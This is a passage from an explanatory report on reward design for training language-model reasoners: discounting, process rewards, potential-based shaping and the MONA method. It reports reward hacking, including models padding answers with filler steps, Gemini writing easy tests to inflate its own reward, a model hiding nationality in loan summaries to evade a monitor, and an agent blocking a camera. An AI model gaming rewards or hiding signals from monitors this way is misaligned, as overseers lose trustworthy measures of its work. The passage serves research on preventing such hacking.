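Ayoub and colleagues searched for the lowest γ that kept accuracy on the training problems at least as high as without discounting. They also penalised large departures from a recent copy of the model, because a model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose its ability to reason. Where discounted training would have processed less text, they adjusted the number of answers sampled to keep the comparison fair.

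| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, no discounting | Accuracy, discounting | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 to 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 to 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 to 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 to 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 to 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 to 800 |
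| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 to 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 to 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 to 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 to 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 to 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 to 684 |

All of these benchmarks are sets of maths problems. Discounting shortened answers by 13% to 43%, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 points. The first four rows are averages over three training runs. The large gains on AMC and AIME are less certain because these are small sets of competition problems. The 5-point gain on AIME amounts to fewer than two of its 30 problems.

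In a separate test with Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ continued to shorten answers but could reduce accuracy. The experiments capped answers at 4,096 tokens or fewer, so they don't show how well the method works for much longer reasoning.

### A short answer or a long one

The following example is this report's own. Suppose a model can give a short answer of 1,000 tokens that is right 60% of the time or a long answer of 10,000 tokens that is right 90% of the time. With discounting, the long answer is better when

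0.9γ^10,000 > 0.6γ^1,000,

which holds for γ above about 0.999955. That corresponds to a horizon of about 22,000 tokens, more than twice the length of the long answer.

A linear penalty subtracts a fixed amount λ per token, whether or not the answer is right. The long answer is better when 0.9 − 10,000λ is greater than 0.6 − 1,000λ, which means λ is below about 0.000033. The table sets λ equal to 1 − γ, so that the first token reduces the reward for a correct answer by about the same amount under both methods.

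| γ | Short, discounted | Long, discounted | λ | Short, linear penalty | Long, linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.543 | 0.331 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0.99996 | 0.576 | 0.603 | 0.00004 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.99999 | 0.594 | 0.814 | 0.00001 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

In the middle row, discounting favours the long answer and the linear penalty favours the short one.

The methods differ more on hard questions. Suppose the two answers are right only 6% and 9% of the time. Discounting multiplies each success rate by a factor that depends on length, so the switch stays at a discount factor of 0.999955. The linear penalty compares the difference in success rates with the cost of the extra tokens, so its switch drops to λ = 0.0000033. At λ = 0.00001, the long answer now has a return of −0.01, so the model would do better to give up at once than to produce it. With discounting, giving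 up is never better than an answer with some chance of success.

Ayoub and colleagues argue that small per-token penalties, like discounting, put accuracy first and length second. This is true if the penalty is small enough, but the two methods can still break ties differently. If two policies are equally accurate but one writes shorter correct answers and much longer wrong ones, discounting favours that policy, while a linear penalty may favour the other.

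Discounting a format reward can also favour shorter answers. If every answer in the original example also earned 0.5 for its format and the designer discounted both rewards, the long answer would be better only when γ is above 0.999973. The model would also have a reason to finish early even when its answer is wrong. If the designer left the format reward undiscounted, it would add the same 0.5 to both options, and the threshold would stay at 0.999955.

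The γ needed for the highest accuracy can also be extremely close to 1. If the long answer were right 60.1% of the time instead of 90%, it would have the higher discounted return only when γ is above 0.9999998. A model trained with any γ low enough to noticeably shorten answers should therefore give up small gains in accuracy that require many extra tokens.

A hard limit of 8,000 tokens rules out the long answer, while a limit of 12,000 has no effect on this choice. If the target is instead an average length of 5,500 tokens, the best policy gives each answer half the time and is right 75% of the time. A penalty that adapts to meet this target should settle near the indifference point, λ = 0.000033.

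### Rewards for intermediate steps

A reward for the final answer doesn't show which reasoning step went wrong. A *process reward model* is a separate model that scores each step, and designers can add its scores to the reward. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this on Qwen2-1.5B. Training with only a reward for correct answers raised accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. When they added the step scores, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data and fell further in later passes.

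The model had learned to pad its answers. One answer had a total return of 146, even though it contained steps such as "Step ready" and "Step nothing", some of which scored only 0.12. A correct answer was worth 5 in the main setup, so 42 steps scoring 0.12 each would be worth more than getting the answer right. The model could also pad a correct answer and collect both rewards. If every step discounted later rewards by γ, adding a filler step would delay the reward for correctness and reduce its value by 5(1 − γ). This loss would exceed the 0.12 gained from the step only if γ were below 0.976, which would also weaken the incentive to solve problems that need many steps.

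Gao and colleagues found that a constant penalty per step could still favour repetition. They tested two other remedies:

- *Clip* subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces positive results with zero, so an extra step can never add reward.
- *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step, so most of the scores cancel over the whole answer.

Accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. The remedies prevented the collapse, but the gain over rewarding only correct answers was less than one percentage point.

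Delta resembles potential-based shaping but leaves the first step's score in the total. Since that score is at most 1 and a correct answer is worth 5, a better-scoring first step could outweigh a loss of up to 20 percentage points in accuracy. From any later step, the remaining rewards add up to that step's score plus the reward for correctness. Delta therefore acts much like using γ = 0 for the step scores and γ = 1 for the final answer.

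*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sum of step scores with the lowest score, which a model can't raise by adding steps. With summed scores and γ = 1, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and average accuracy on five maths benchmarks later fell to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Using the lowest score gave 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training only on verified answers. Combining step scores with verified answers for a tenth of the problems gave 53.3%. These figures come from the best saved version of each model.

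Using the lowest step score also has a weakness, because adding a step can lower it but never raise it. Models trained without verified answers eventually learned to write empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you", starting at training step 270 in one run. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which scores each step without information about whether more steps follow. They also saw models discuss a problem without solving it, and models put everything into one very long step after a change in how training compared answers with each other.

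Checking answers did not prevent every failure. In a run with doubled step rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five updates.

### Potential-based rewards for reasoning

A natural potential for reasoning is the chance of success from the current point. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) estimates this chance by interrupting the reasoning at several points, making the model answer immediately a number of times, and counting how often it is right. An earlier method, MRT, gives each segment of a successful answer a larger bonus when the estimated chance of success at that point is lower. A segment at 0.2 receives a bonus proportional to 0.8, while one at 0.9 receives a bonus proportional to only 0.1. Ai and colleagues argue that a model trained this way can gain by getting into difficulty and recovering,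 much as the bicycle agent gained by turning away from the goal and back.

SHAPE rewards the change in potential, so losing potential is penalised as much as regaining it is rewarded, apart from the effect of a deliberate mismatch in discounting. The final reward is not discounted, but the shaping term uses a discount factor that falls from 1 to 0.9 as a segment gets longer. By the rule for mismatched discount factors, this adds a penalty equal to the potential at the end of the segment multiplied by one minus the factor. At a factor of 0.9, a long segment is penalised 0.08 if it leaves the chance of success at 0.8, but only 0.01 if it leaves it at 0.1. The model can therefore explore with little penalty while it is stuck, but is encouraged to finish once it is likely to be right.

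This length penalty can change the optimal policy, as Ai and colleagues intend. They prove that a correct answer always gets a higher reward than an incorrect one, whatever their lengths. But a policy's return averages over correct and incorrect answers, so the proof doesn't rule out an optimal policy that gives up some accuracy for shorter answers.

Across five maths benchmarks, SHAPE still raised average accuracy compared with training on final answers alone, from 52.1% to 54.7% for one model, from 55.6% to 59.4% for another and from 74.4% to 77.5% for a third. It also used 23% to 32% fewer tokens. SHAPE gives extra weight to tokens where the model was uncertain, so the shaping term may not account for all of the improvement.

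Other researchers refer to the shaping theorem but differ in how closely they meet its conditions. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the theorem only as a guide to designing good rewards for proof steps.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims that its bonus for reasoning quality preserves the optimal policy, but its shaping terms add up to the bonus for the finished response because the potential is zero at the start and not at the end. Grześ identified this problem in episodes that end. The leftover bonus can rank one correct answer above another, so the potential-based shaping theorem does not support the claim.

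### Discounting over an agent's turns

A language model working as an agent alternates between writing and receiving results from tools or users, and a designer can count each of these *turns* as one step. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) applies potential-based shaping to turns and states the two conditions that guarantee shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged: the shaping term uses the same discount factor as the return, and the final potential is zero. In its setting, the only reward besides the shaping term comes after a fixed number of turns, so discounting can't change which action is best.

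An agent's preference between two plans can depend on whether γ applies per turn or per token. Suppose the agent can solve a task in 20 turns of 500 tokens each or in 5 turns of 4,000 tokens each, with the same chance of success. Discounting per turn favours the second plan, although it uses twice as many tokens, while discounting per token favours the first. With a γ of 0.99 per turn, the second plan keeps 95% of its reward, but the same γ per token would reduce the reward of both plans to almost zero.

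*TACO* (2026) tests whether the model can answer correctly before and after it uses a tool, and rewards the difference. This reward has the potential-based form with γ = 1. But training rescales rewards within groups of answers, and the test only approximates the chance of success. *TACO* therefore treats the theorem as support for the form of its reward, not as a guarantee for the whole method.

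### Approval instead of a long horizon

A longer horizon also lets an agent prepare a reward hack in one step and profit from it in another. To remove this incentive, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. The approval expresses how useful the overseer expects the action to be later and must not depend on what actually happens next.

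If the approval equals the best achievable return from the next state, the resulting policy is optimal for the original task. If it equals the return an expert would get from there, the policy does at least as well as the expert.

Approval works as a reward only if γ stays at 0. With a long horizon, an agent could stay in a promising state and collect approval on every step, like the agent that stayed in the means state in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example.

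Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards in the two environments that involve language models.

Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of Gemini's own tests that it passed. Under ordinary training, Gemini learned to write easy tests, which raised its reward but led to poor results on hidden tests. With MONA, Gemini received less reward but did better on the hidden tests.

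The code reward also included a length penalty of 0.002 per character, which could outweigh the benefit of passing more tests, although the paper describes it as small. A 100-character program that passes seven of ten tests earns 0.5, while a 400-character program that passes all ten earns 0.2. Both methods created this incentive to write short code, but only ordinary training could lead the model to choose easier tests in advance so that short code would be enough.

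In a loan application task, the model summarised each application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Without using nationality, the model could therefore earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

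With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4, and the monitor almost never penalised it. The model had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance dropped sharply. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4 and the swap made no difference. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, and the model given ordinary training still used hidden signals instead of mentioning nationality openly.

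**Blocking a camera.** An agent on a 4 × 4 grid is meant to push one box into a hole. It receives 1 for each box that goes in and −0.01 per step, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both. Suppose the intended solution takes 4 steps, while blocking the camera gets the boxes in on steps 12 and 20. Without discounting, the return is 0.96 for the intended solution and 1.8 for blocking. Ignoring the step cost, blocking has the higher return whenever γ is above about 0.94.

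In a version with neural networks, ordinary training led to blocking in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, blocking fell to 0% and the intended behaviour rose to 99.9%. The approval in this environment came from a policy already known to behave well, which a designer would not normally have. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking.

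### Limits of MONA

MONA can prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. Because of this drawback, they advised against using MONA on the systems available in 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

It also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that hard-codes the expected answer to each test. A long enough step could contain an entire harmful plan, so the designer has to choose steps short enough for the overseer to judge. A slightly longer horizon is not always better. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

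Hacking returned when the approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used that decision as approval for the summary. The model again learned to signal nationality, because the fixed copy responded to the summary's tone. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Richard Ngo's earlier objection that a model trained with a short horizon may still learn to pursue longer-term goals.

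Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reproduced the table-based version of the camera experiment and confirmed the 91.5% and 0% figures using the original team's released data rather than new training runs. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with approval learned from examples of good and bad behaviour. The best of these agents never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Most settings had only one run. Each run lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agents may have avoided hacking only because they had barely learned to do anything.
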